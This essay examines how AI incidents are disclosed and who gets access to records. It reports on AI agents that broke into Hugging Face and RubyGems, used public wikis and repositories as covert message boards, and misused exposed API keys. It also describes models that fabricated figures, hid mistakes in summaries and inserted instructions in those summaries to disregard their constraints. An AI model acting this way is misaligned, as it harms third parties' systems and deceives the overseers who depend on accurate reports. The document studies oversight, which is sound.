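The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community it was responsible for the attack. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) sees two possible explanations. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to contact RubyGems.

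The remedy depends on whether OpenAI knew about the attack. If it did not, a duty to publish known incidents would not have revealed it, and outsiders found what insiders had missed. If OpenAI did know, its silence left RubyGems without an explanation for four months. A private message would have given RubyGems most of what it needed, but might not have reached the users whose keys were at risk or other services that agents could misuse in the same way.

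### What outsiders cannot find

By September 9, outside researchers had found a dozen more websites that OpenAI's agents had used. Fortune (2026) suggested that this would add to doubts about how well companies oversee their own systems. Volunteers formed a group called Swarmchasers to look for more. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that the volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class.

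Most of these finds consisted of a few posts, and much of the evidence lacked independent confirmation. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but usually could not tell which company ran them. A developer could often settle that by searching its logs for the same text.

Even on DseWiki, the researchers could not tell whether the agents were being trained or tested. They also could not read the agents' private reasoning, which they think would reveal much more about the agents' motives and strategy.

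Outsiders also find only some types of incident. DseWiki was easy to study because it saves every edit longer than 64 characters, but some pages on other sites are permanently lost. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated on a message board inside OpenAI's systems, where no volunteer could have found it. Outside searches are therefore a poor guide to how often incidents happen, and the incidents they miss may be more serious.

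### OpenAI's reporting framework

On September 16 OpenAI published the framework it had promised after the wiki story, along with six reports. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* and other coverage describe the six cases:

- An unreleased model inserted instructions to disregard its normal constraints into the summaries it used to continue its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
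- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol altered its summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from users.
- A model asked for earnings figures found an exposed API key and used it without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made some up.
- A model correctly answered a question about lakes by running some code. Asked for a source, it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that.
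- Models used a software repository as a message board.
- Agents that were supposed to use only local files shared them through a public file-hosting site.

OpenAI's framework for reporting unexpected model behaviour should speed up disclosure. OpenAI discovered the lake and API key cases on May 25, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and the public heard of them 114 days later. Under the framework, OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It will publish even when it does not fully understand the behaviour or has not yet fixed it. Any employee can flag a case.

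But OpenAI still decides whether to disclose a flagged case and how much to investigate it first. Complicated cases, including those that involve notifying third parties, have no fixed timetable. The Standard reported that OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face incident in that category. The cases that matter most to outsiders may therefore have no deadline.

OpenAI also warned that the six reports did not cover all known cases or the full range of severity, and should not be used to measure how often incidents occur. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the company plans to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Until it does, outsiders cannot show that OpenAI has broken its own rules by omitting a case. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI knew of far more losses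 of control than it had made public.

OpenAI has conceded much of the argument for publication. In a post reported by ITPro, the company accepted that outsiders should be able to check the evidence behind decisions on how AI develops. The remaining disagreement is largely about who selects that evidence.

### Anthropic's disclosures

In early September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which its agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission. In October it acknowledged other unintended actions during testing, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the 20 incomplete visa applications.

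Unlike OpenAI's six reports, Anthropic's announcement of its first three cases gave the number of test logs searched, about 141,000. Readers could therefore work out that Anthropic had found roughly one break-in per 47,000 logs. That rate is not reliable, because it depends on which logs Anthropic searched and what it searched for. A search for break-ins might miss an agent that sent a message it shouldn't have. Anthropic did not notice July's false tip until late September, well after it had announced the results of that search.

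Anthropic chose what to look for, which actions to call unintended and when to tell people. Outsiders can learn a lot from the cases it described but cannot tell how many it missed or left out.

### What public databases add

Public incident databases let anyone look up events without relying on a company's own list. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs one with AI-written summaries. Its entries on the German wiki show how much care such a database needs.

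The OECD has at least three entries on the German wiki incident. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to spring 2024, two years too early. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has them starting in May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the wiki incident with the attack on Hugging Face, although the researchers who found the wiki posts believe different agents were responsible. Someone who counted entries by year would find incidents in 2023 and 2024 that never happened.

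Incident databases are useful for finding past cases and learning what kinds of harm people have reported, but they are much less useful for measuring trends, because a rise in entries may mean more incidents, more press coverage or more duplicates. They also tend to omit incidents until journalists cover them. The agents' edits to DseWiki had been public since May, but the OECD's entries date from September, when journalists wrote about them. Companies could fix many of these problems by publishing a dated notice of each incident with its own reference number.

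### Findings that never reach other developers

Even when someone reports a problem, the report often goes no further than the company that received it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. It defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour that could violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not it has caused harm.

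A study of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws found that recipients do not share reports with other groups by default, although eight of the systems involve some coordination between organisations. This matters most for flaws that affect many models, such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' chatbots, because the person who finds one has to report it to each company separately. OpenAI's form for security flaws has seven fields, while one from MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, has 53. Many of the AI researchers interviewed for the study did not know that some of the reporting channels existed.

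The forms also often omit details that developers need to fix a problem, such as the model's version and whether the person reached it through a website, an app or another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the model's name.

Longpre and colleagues built a system that turns one submission into a standard report and, if the reporter wishes, sends it to several developers, coordinators and databases. The system can therefore reach several companies without full publication, but someone still has to choose the recipients. Publication also reaches organisations that nobody thought of, as when OpenAI's public statement on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own logs.

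### Could raw records mislead people?

Raw records can mislead. One of the RubyGems agents described its package as a "malicious crawler/exfil" for documents from Southwark, a London borough. ("Exfil" is short for exfiltration, or smuggling data out.) A reader who saw only that line would think the agent was stealing secrets, but the documents were already public. Even METR's specialists misread parts of OpenAI's transcripts at first.

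But summaries mislead people too, and readers cannot correct a summary without the record behind it. Anyone can check the OECD's dates against the wiki's edit history. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered the agents' tampering with DseWiki a hacking attempt, and OpenAI disagreed. Other experts can examine the posts and decide who is right.

Von Arx and colleagues published their data with an explanation and a tool for browsing it, and invited others to write their own analyses. They tried to remove all personal information and left out ordinary users' edits. Few people will read 18,000 posts, but the public can benefit from the work of those who do. A developer worried about misreadings can publish its own interpretation alongside the records.

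### Do open companies get more of the blame?

OpenAI promptly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack and then faced hostile letters, subpoenas and a lawsuit. A company that had a similar incident and never mentioned it would have faced none of these. If the public judges danger by the number of disclosures, the company that reports its incidents most honestly will look the most dangerous.

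Staying silent about an incident can also hurt a company's reputation, but only if somebody discovers the incident. Suppose that a company receives a certain amount of blame for disclosing an incident and twice as much if it is caught hiding one. It can then expect less blame from staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. That chance was fairly high for the wiki, where the posts were in a public edit history, but it would be very low for an incident inside a company's own network. A company that cared only about its reputation would disclose mainly the incidents that outsiders were likely to find anyway.

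The objection is therefore strong against relying on voluntary publication, but weaker against a rule like the one Johnston wants, which would require every developer to disclose. Companies could also publish how many runs they had searched, so that a thorough search did not look like a bad safety record. But a legal duty may not be enough. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest.

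## Access for people and organisations that were harmed

If a law made every developer publish its incidents, the people and organisations affected would learn that something had happened to them, but often not the details they need. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company needs to know which passwords to replace. A family suing over a death needs to show what a chatbot wrote in the weeks before it. Both need detailed records of a single event, but they don't need those records to be public.

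People and organisations that were harmed have a narrower claim to records than the public does, and usually a stronger one. A developer can meet much of the public's demand with totals or a selection of cases, but these don't help someone repairing a particular server. The developer also has fewer good reasons to refuse an affected party, because trade secrets won't reach competitors if only the victim's lawyers and experts read the records and they keep them confidential. Only the fear of lawsuits becomes a stronger objection, because an affected party is the reader most likely to sue.

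### What Hugging Face could work out alone

Hugging Face's own logs recorded what the attacking agents did on its servers, but it needed luck to learn much of the rest. The agents were working from a code sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) that they had taken over on another company's cloud. While trying to stop the attack, Hugging Face's staff managed to retrieve some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. They matched these with the company's own logs to reconstruct the roughly 17,600 actions in its timeline, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

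Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the logs of the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but a smaller victim might not have had the hardware to run the model.

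Hugging Face learned from this evidence how the intruders had got in and what they had read, but not which model was behind the attack. OpenAI didn't know either. When it first contacted Hugging Face, on July 17 by its own account, it asked as a customer whether the attack had exposed any of OpenAI's data.

Stolen credentials linked the two companies' incidents. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored online, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the agents' storage account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange. Each company had part of the evidence, but neither had recognised the other's incident, which shows why affected parties and developers need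 to compare records early.

OpenAI's records then added facts that Hugging Face could not have established alone. For example, one agent had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the agents' internal message board, where any other agent could get them. A company that doesn't know where its stolen credentials have gone has to replace far more credentials as a precaution, which Hugging Face began to do.

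The records also showed that on May 13 an agent had used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. On May 26 other agents used six such credentials to create a repository on the site, and one of them then set up a web proxy there (a program that relays internet traffic). OpenAI has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July attack. But investigators of a break-in want to know whether the intruder has been there before, and Hugging Face could not have told from its own logs that these visitors were OpenAI's agents.

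Even OpenAI could not answer everything. It had failed to preserve about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity, according to Fortune (2026).

The two companies dealt with much of this privately. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction and gave its staff access to models for defensive security work. But ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI on July 25 to release details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. According to TechSpot, he wanted complete traces of what the models had done.

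Delangue's request combines two claims. As a victim, Hugging Face had a strong claim to every record that concerned its own systems. Being attacked does not strengthen its claim that outside researchers should also have the traces. That claim depends on the general arguments for and against publication.

### Other services and their customers

On July 28 OpenAI announced that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it would continue to notify the services' owners directly, but it did not name them.

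Seetharaman, Satter and Cai reported the same day that one of the services was Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, whose chief technology officer confirmed that the agents had exploited a customer's code. The customer had left open a connection that let anyone on the internet run programs. An unnamed source told Axios that the system had ties to CyberGym, the project behind the benchmark the agents were trying to solve. OpenAI's technical report in August named Modal, but referred to another affected service only as "Organization 1".

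Leaving out a victim's name can protect it. A company that has left a system exposed may not want customers or other attackers to find out, and a private notice gives it the facts without the publicity. But a notice sent to the owner of a service may not reach the customer whose account the agents used. Modal said, correctly as far as anyone knows, that its platform had not been compromised, but an intruder had gained full control of a customer's container (the walled-off space in which the customer's code ran). Unless the developer contacts such customers directly, they depend on the service to tell them.

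Smaller organisations had a harder time getting a response from OpenAI. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts DseWiki and five other wikis that OpenAI's agents used as message boards. In September he told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. Satter and Seetharaman reported that the company sent him an unsigned email a few hours after they presented their findings to it, and that he said the email fell "considerably short" of what he expected. DseWiki's operator had already spent hours cleaning up. The University of Toronto, whose link shortener the agents had allegedly used, heard from OpenAI at around the same time as Leitner.

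OpenAI told ITPro that it was prioritising its review by the type and severity of the impact on third parties (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). That is a sensible way to order an investigation, but a weaker reason to delay a notice, since a company doesn't need to know why its agents have been posting on a website before it tells the owner.

Some of the people harmed would need only a one-sentence notice. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes how agents' queries to an FBI crime-statistics database ended up in a public log at Vanderbilt University, along with one user's access key. That user needed to know that the key was exposed but didn't need a transcript.

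Many victims cannot ask for records because they don't know they were harmed. After Anthropic found in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, it tried to contact all three on the next working day. It could reach only two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, from January, which it found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. That organisation therefore went more than six months without a warning from Anthropic.

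A right of access that depends on a request would not have helped these organisations. The developer has to notify them first, and the notice should give them enough detail to check their own systems: the dates, the accounts and machines involved, the internet addresses the agents used, and anything the agents read, changed or left behind. The developer should also promise in the notice to preserve the full logs. A small organisation may need a month to find somebody who can interpret the notice, and by then the developer might have deleted the evidence under its ordinary retention rules.

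### Families who ask for chat logs

When someone who had been talking to a chatbot dies, the family often knows about the conversations but may not be able to open the account that contains them.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut, and then himself. He had posted some of his conversations with ChatGPT online. In these, the chatbot affirmed his beliefs that a printer in the house was a surveillance device and that his mother had tried to poison him. Fortune (2025) reported that he and the chatbot did not discuss killing her or himself in the public conversations. Adams's estate sued OpenAI that December, and alleges that the company declined to provide the full chat history.

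According to Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, the estate says in its complaint that OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement. The summary also mentions an Ars Technica report that OpenAI had no clear policy on the data of users who die. Without a clear policy, a family cannot tell whether a refusal follows a general rule or is a tactic in their case.

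Soelberg's estate filed its own suit later that month. Its lawyers were also still seeking transcripts of his last days, according to Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, allowed both suits to continue, in a ruling that was not about access to the logs. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether the chatbot caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's suicide.

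The missing conversations could help either side, since they might show ChatGPT encouraging Soelberg or urging him to see a doctor. OpenAI has itself argued that excerpts are misleading. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, it told the court that a "full reading of his chat history" showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). This is a fair point, but it also strongly supports giving Adams's estate the full history, because otherwise only OpenAI can check whether the excerpts are representative.

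Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California over the killing of eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the ChatGPT account of the killer, Jesse Van Rootselaar, the previous June for violent content but had not told the police, and she had opened a second account. The company asked the court to keep the chat logs sealed, and a judge addressed their confidentiality on December 3, 2026.

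Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) sets out OpenAI's three grounds:

- **The Canadian police investigation.** OpenAI argued that early disclosure could harm it. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley noted that no Canadian authority had asked her to seal anything. The police knew of the request and took no position.
- **The Stored Communications Act.** This US law restricts when companies may disclose their users' electronic communications. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that it applied to ChatGPT.
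- **Privacy law in British Columbia.** Corley found OpenAI's reference to it vague. In more than a month, nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest, and the provincial government opposed sealing.

CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley agreed to the plaintiffs' request to redact advice on making explosives and other weapons. She refused their request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the case. The documents are due to become public on December 8, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

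The ruling gives Adams's estate limited help. Corley was deciding what the public could read in documents that the plaintiffs had already filed, including complaints that drew on the logs, whereas Adams's estate still needs to obtain its logs. Corley also found only that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applied, so OpenAI or another developer could make a better argument later. Still, a developer whose privacy argument fails to prevent public disclosure can expect more difficulty using it to withhold logs from one family's lawyers.

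### The privacy of dead users and the people they mention

OpenAI may have a legitimate reason to be cautious about these logs. People tell chatbots things they hide from their families, and the relative who asks for the conversations may be the person the user was hiding those things from. If relatives could routinely read everything after a death, some living users would stop confiding in chatbots, including perhaps a few who have nobody else to talk to.

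The conversations also concern people who never agreed to be discussed. According to the Soelberg lawsuit, ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg that his friends were trying to kill him. Those friends have an interest in keeping their names out of a court file, and Soelberg's estate can't waive that interest for them.

But the user's privacy is a weak reason to refuse the user's own estate, which acts for the user and needs the conversations to pursue a claim. The EU's data protection regulation doesn't cover the dead, and leaves member states to decide whether to protect their data. Adams's estate has a less obvious claim to the conversations because she was not the user, but they discussed her, and the estate says they led to her death.

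A court could limit disclosure of the logs to certain dates or topics. That works well when the question is what a chatbot wrote about a particular person, but badly when it is what caused a death. In the Raine case, OpenAI relied on the boy's statements that he had been at risk for several years before he used ChatGPT. A family that received only the last month of conversations could not check a defence like that.

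Another drawback of keyword searches is that the developer usually runs them. News organisations suing OpenAI over copyright first asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs, then accepted its offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search for keywords and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. A magistrate judge rejected this in November 2025, and a district judge later upheld her decision, according to Mondaq.

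If a court can order a company to hand over millions of strangers' conversations in a copyright dispute, privacy can hardly be an absolute bar to handing over one person's conversations in a case about a death. The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI could remove identifying details from the 20 million logs, but Soelberg would remain identifiable in a case about him. Protecting his privacy, and that of the people he mentioned, therefore requires limits on who may read the logs and what they may do with them, which courts can impose through protective orders.

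### The EU's Product Liability Directive

A new EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, will give claimants a clearer right to evidence. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and AI developers as manufacturers. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the developer was careless.

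Under Article 9, a claimant who has gone to court and presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask for relevant evidence that the defendant holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, considering the interests of everyone concerned, including third parties such as friends named in a chat log. It can also require a party to present evidence in an easily understandable form if the cost is reasonable, which could matter a great deal when the evidence is a transcript of several million tokens. Defendants have a similar right to evidence from claimants.

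The court considers trade secrets when deciding what disclosure is proportionate, but the defendant cannot block disclosure just because it would reveal a trade secret. If the court orders such disclosure, it can act to keep the secret confidential during and after the case, for example by limiting who may read a document.

Under Article 10, if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this. A separate presumption, that the defect caused the damage, applies if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, and the claimant has shown that they are likely.

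Suppose that in 2028 a family in Ireland sues over a suicide, and the developer defies a court order to hand over the person's conversations with its chatbot. The court presumes that the chatbot was defective. But the family still has to show that the defect caused the death, and suicide can have many causes. The conversations were probably the best evidence of what part the chatbot played. If they were damaging enough, the developer might therefore prefer the presumption to disclosure, although it would then struggle to prove that something else caused the death.

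The plausibility threshold creates another difficulty. A family that has found some of the conversations on a phone can probably meet it, but one whose relative deleted everything may have little to show a judge except that the person used the chatbot often.

The directive will also leave out most of the affected parties discussed so far. Only individuals can claim, which excludes Hugging Face. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work. Financial loss and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves, so the traveller in the invented example whose passport an AI agent leaked could not claim either. The new rules apply only to products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, so they would not cover the deaths of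 Adams and Raine even if those had happened in Europe.

Developers may also argue that a chatbot's answer is not a product, because the directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. A claimant could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer, and courts will have to decide. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but a claimant can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

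### When the developer is the outsider

Sometimes the developer doesn't have the records. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. The American military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

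To find out, an investigator would need to know what information went into the system, what Claude produced from it, if anything, and what the officers who approved the strike saw and did. The military and its contractor would hold those records. Anthropic could explain how that version of Claude tends to fail, but not whether it failed in this case. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders could not check that claim.

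A law requiring developers to disclose incident records would not have helped the families in Minab, because Anthropic apparently had none to disclose. The families also have almost no chance of getting records through an American court, since US law bars most claims against the government over combat or injuries in foreign countries. A duty to investigate and explain would have to fall on the military as the user of the system.

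Anthropic also has a reason to find out whether Claude contributed to the choice of target. If it did, the same error could recur wherever customers use Claude to analyse out-of-date information. A developer's contracts could ask customers to report any serious incident to which its model may have contributed, with enough detail for the developer to look for the fault. Military customers would probably insist on secrecy, but developer staff with security clearances could read the records on the customer's premises.

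## Outside evaluators who see confidential records

A bereaved family or a hacked company needs the records of only one event, but judging whether a developer's safeguards work, or how dangerous its newest models are becoming, requires evidence from across the company. No developer will publish all of that evidence. A popular proposal is to let a trusted, competent outsider read all of it in confidence and publish a reasoned judgement.

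Developers now make this argument themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be accountable to the public, but that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One big difference is that a bank examiner works for a government that can force the bank to show its records, while an AI evaluator usually needs the developer's permission.

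Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, list nuclear power, meat production and drug manufacturing among the industries with on-site inspections. They argue that embedded evaluators can examine working systems that a developer could not safely send out, and can ask the staff who run those systems about anything surprising. The first trial supports this argument. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Outsiders usually test a model by sending it tasks over the internet, which gives them no access to that monitoring system.

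### From scope to publication

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which began in 2025, show how a confidential review works. Anthropic sets out in each report how much danger it thinks its models pose and why, and METR then checks the argument.

The parties first agree on the scope of the review. In spring 2026, METR reviewed only the section of Anthropic's February report on the risk of a catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automated research and development. A small team can manage one section, but the public learns nothing about the other sections from its verdict.

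For the 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The documents are probably the best evidence of the three, since nobody wrote them for an evaluator. METR tried to indicate wherever its conclusions drew on nonpublic evidence.

In return, the evaluator agrees to keep the information confidential. METR sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. The METR team that now works inside Anthropic is not allowed to share its work even with METR colleagues who have other projects with the company.

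Next the evaluator writes a draft and the developer comments on it. This catches mistakes, but it also gives the developer a chance to fix its report before anyone reads the criticism. METR dealt with this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It had a version from February 11 and received a revised one on March 3. METR published a review of each and recommended the first review to readers because it covered the report as METR had originally received it. It did the same for the February risk report. If METR had reviewed only the revised versions, readers would not have learned what was wrong with the originals.

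The developer also decides what to redact. METR had read the full sabotage report, so its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* could cover the redactions in the public version as well as the argument.

In May, METR (2026) published its finding that the February section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the model's use inside the company. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to prove much, and it noticed that Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The criticism was useful anyway, because the same weak method might lead to the wrong conclusion about a more dangerous model.

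### The autumn dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for evaluators. It added that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information.

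But in October Reuters reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies also worried that embedded staff could take secrets to rivals. As late as October 5, both were asking for strict editorial control. By October 8, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

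The parties were also discussing whether company employees should watch embedded teams at work, and whether to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues include supervision among the reasonable ways to protect intellectual property, but an employee is less likely to tell an evaluator about a problem with a colleague listening. A ban on working for two developers at once would also reduce the supply of evaluators, who are already scarce. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) cites an estimate that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work.

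Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate and established a working relationship with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

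Much of the Reuters account is consistent with these replies. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some evaluators' reports. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but a developer can control much of a report without that power. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so a company that rarely consents could have nearly as much control under such a clause as it would with a right to approve the report.

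### Anthropic's terms and the evaluators' conditions

On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter setting out what evaluators wanted. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October. Anthropic announced its own terms on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier, and METR is in the third. The table compares the tiers with the letter.

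| | Forum's letter | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publication** | Evaluator has full editorial control | Anthropic must approve | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| **Redaction** | Within a time limit, and only for intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety | Anthropic can make approval depend on it | Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly | As in the second tier, within narrow categories fixed in advance |
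| **Access** | Equal to that of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | Narrow investigations | More information | Roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams |

METR's terms on editorial control come close to the letter's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. The four developers in METR's pilot earlier in the year could not veto the final report either, but METR let any company leave without the public knowing before that company approved the use of its non-public information. A company could therefore have left because it disliked where the work was heading.

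SecureBio's terms do not meet the letter's condition, which makes no exception for new evaluators. Anthropic has a reason for a trial period, since newcomers may misread what they see. But a right to comment on drafts would let Anthropic address misreadings, while a right of approval also lets it block a correct report. SecureBio is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic also decides when to promote an evaluator, and says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. SecureBio therefore has a reason to please the company while judging one of its most serious risks.

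The two sides agree that developers may redact trade secrets, but they differ on what evaluators may read. The signatories would withhold only sensitive data that belong to customers and other third parties, whereas Anthropic also withholds legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it generally tries to share these details when they really matter, after an internal check. The exception for legal privilege could become the more important of the two, because an incident analysis directed by a company's lawyers may be privileged, and an evaluator could need exactly that analysis.

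The letter's signatories also want developers to avoid evaluators with which they do other significant business. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Accenture's commercial interest in Anthropic's success seems to be the kind of tie the signatories want to rule out. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

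Anthropic does better on the letter's demand for several evaluators with different expertise. It has three and is talking to others, including Hugging Face. The signatories also want evaluators to be able to say publicly where they disagree with each other, take concerns directly to the company's board, and have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Reuters' account of Anthropic's terms covers none of these. Charnock and colleagues suggest that serious unresolved concerns at Anthropic go to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, and, as a last resort, to a government.

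The forum also has an older, more detailed standard from 2025, AEF-1, which the letter cites as an example of terms that others could codify. Evaluators following AEF-1 publish their answers to a checklist about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Several organisations have adopted it voluntarily. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra model before release, OpenAI agreed to five days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed that it had received four days.

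AEF-1 did not get SecureBio more time, but it is the reason the public knows how rushed the work was. Embedded evaluators should have less trouble with deadlines, since they can begin before a model is ready for release. They keep that advantage only if they stay embedded, so Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

### A judgement without its evidence

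Three weeks after Anthropic announced its terms, METR published two documents based on extensive access to the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The other document was METR's own assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.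 Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

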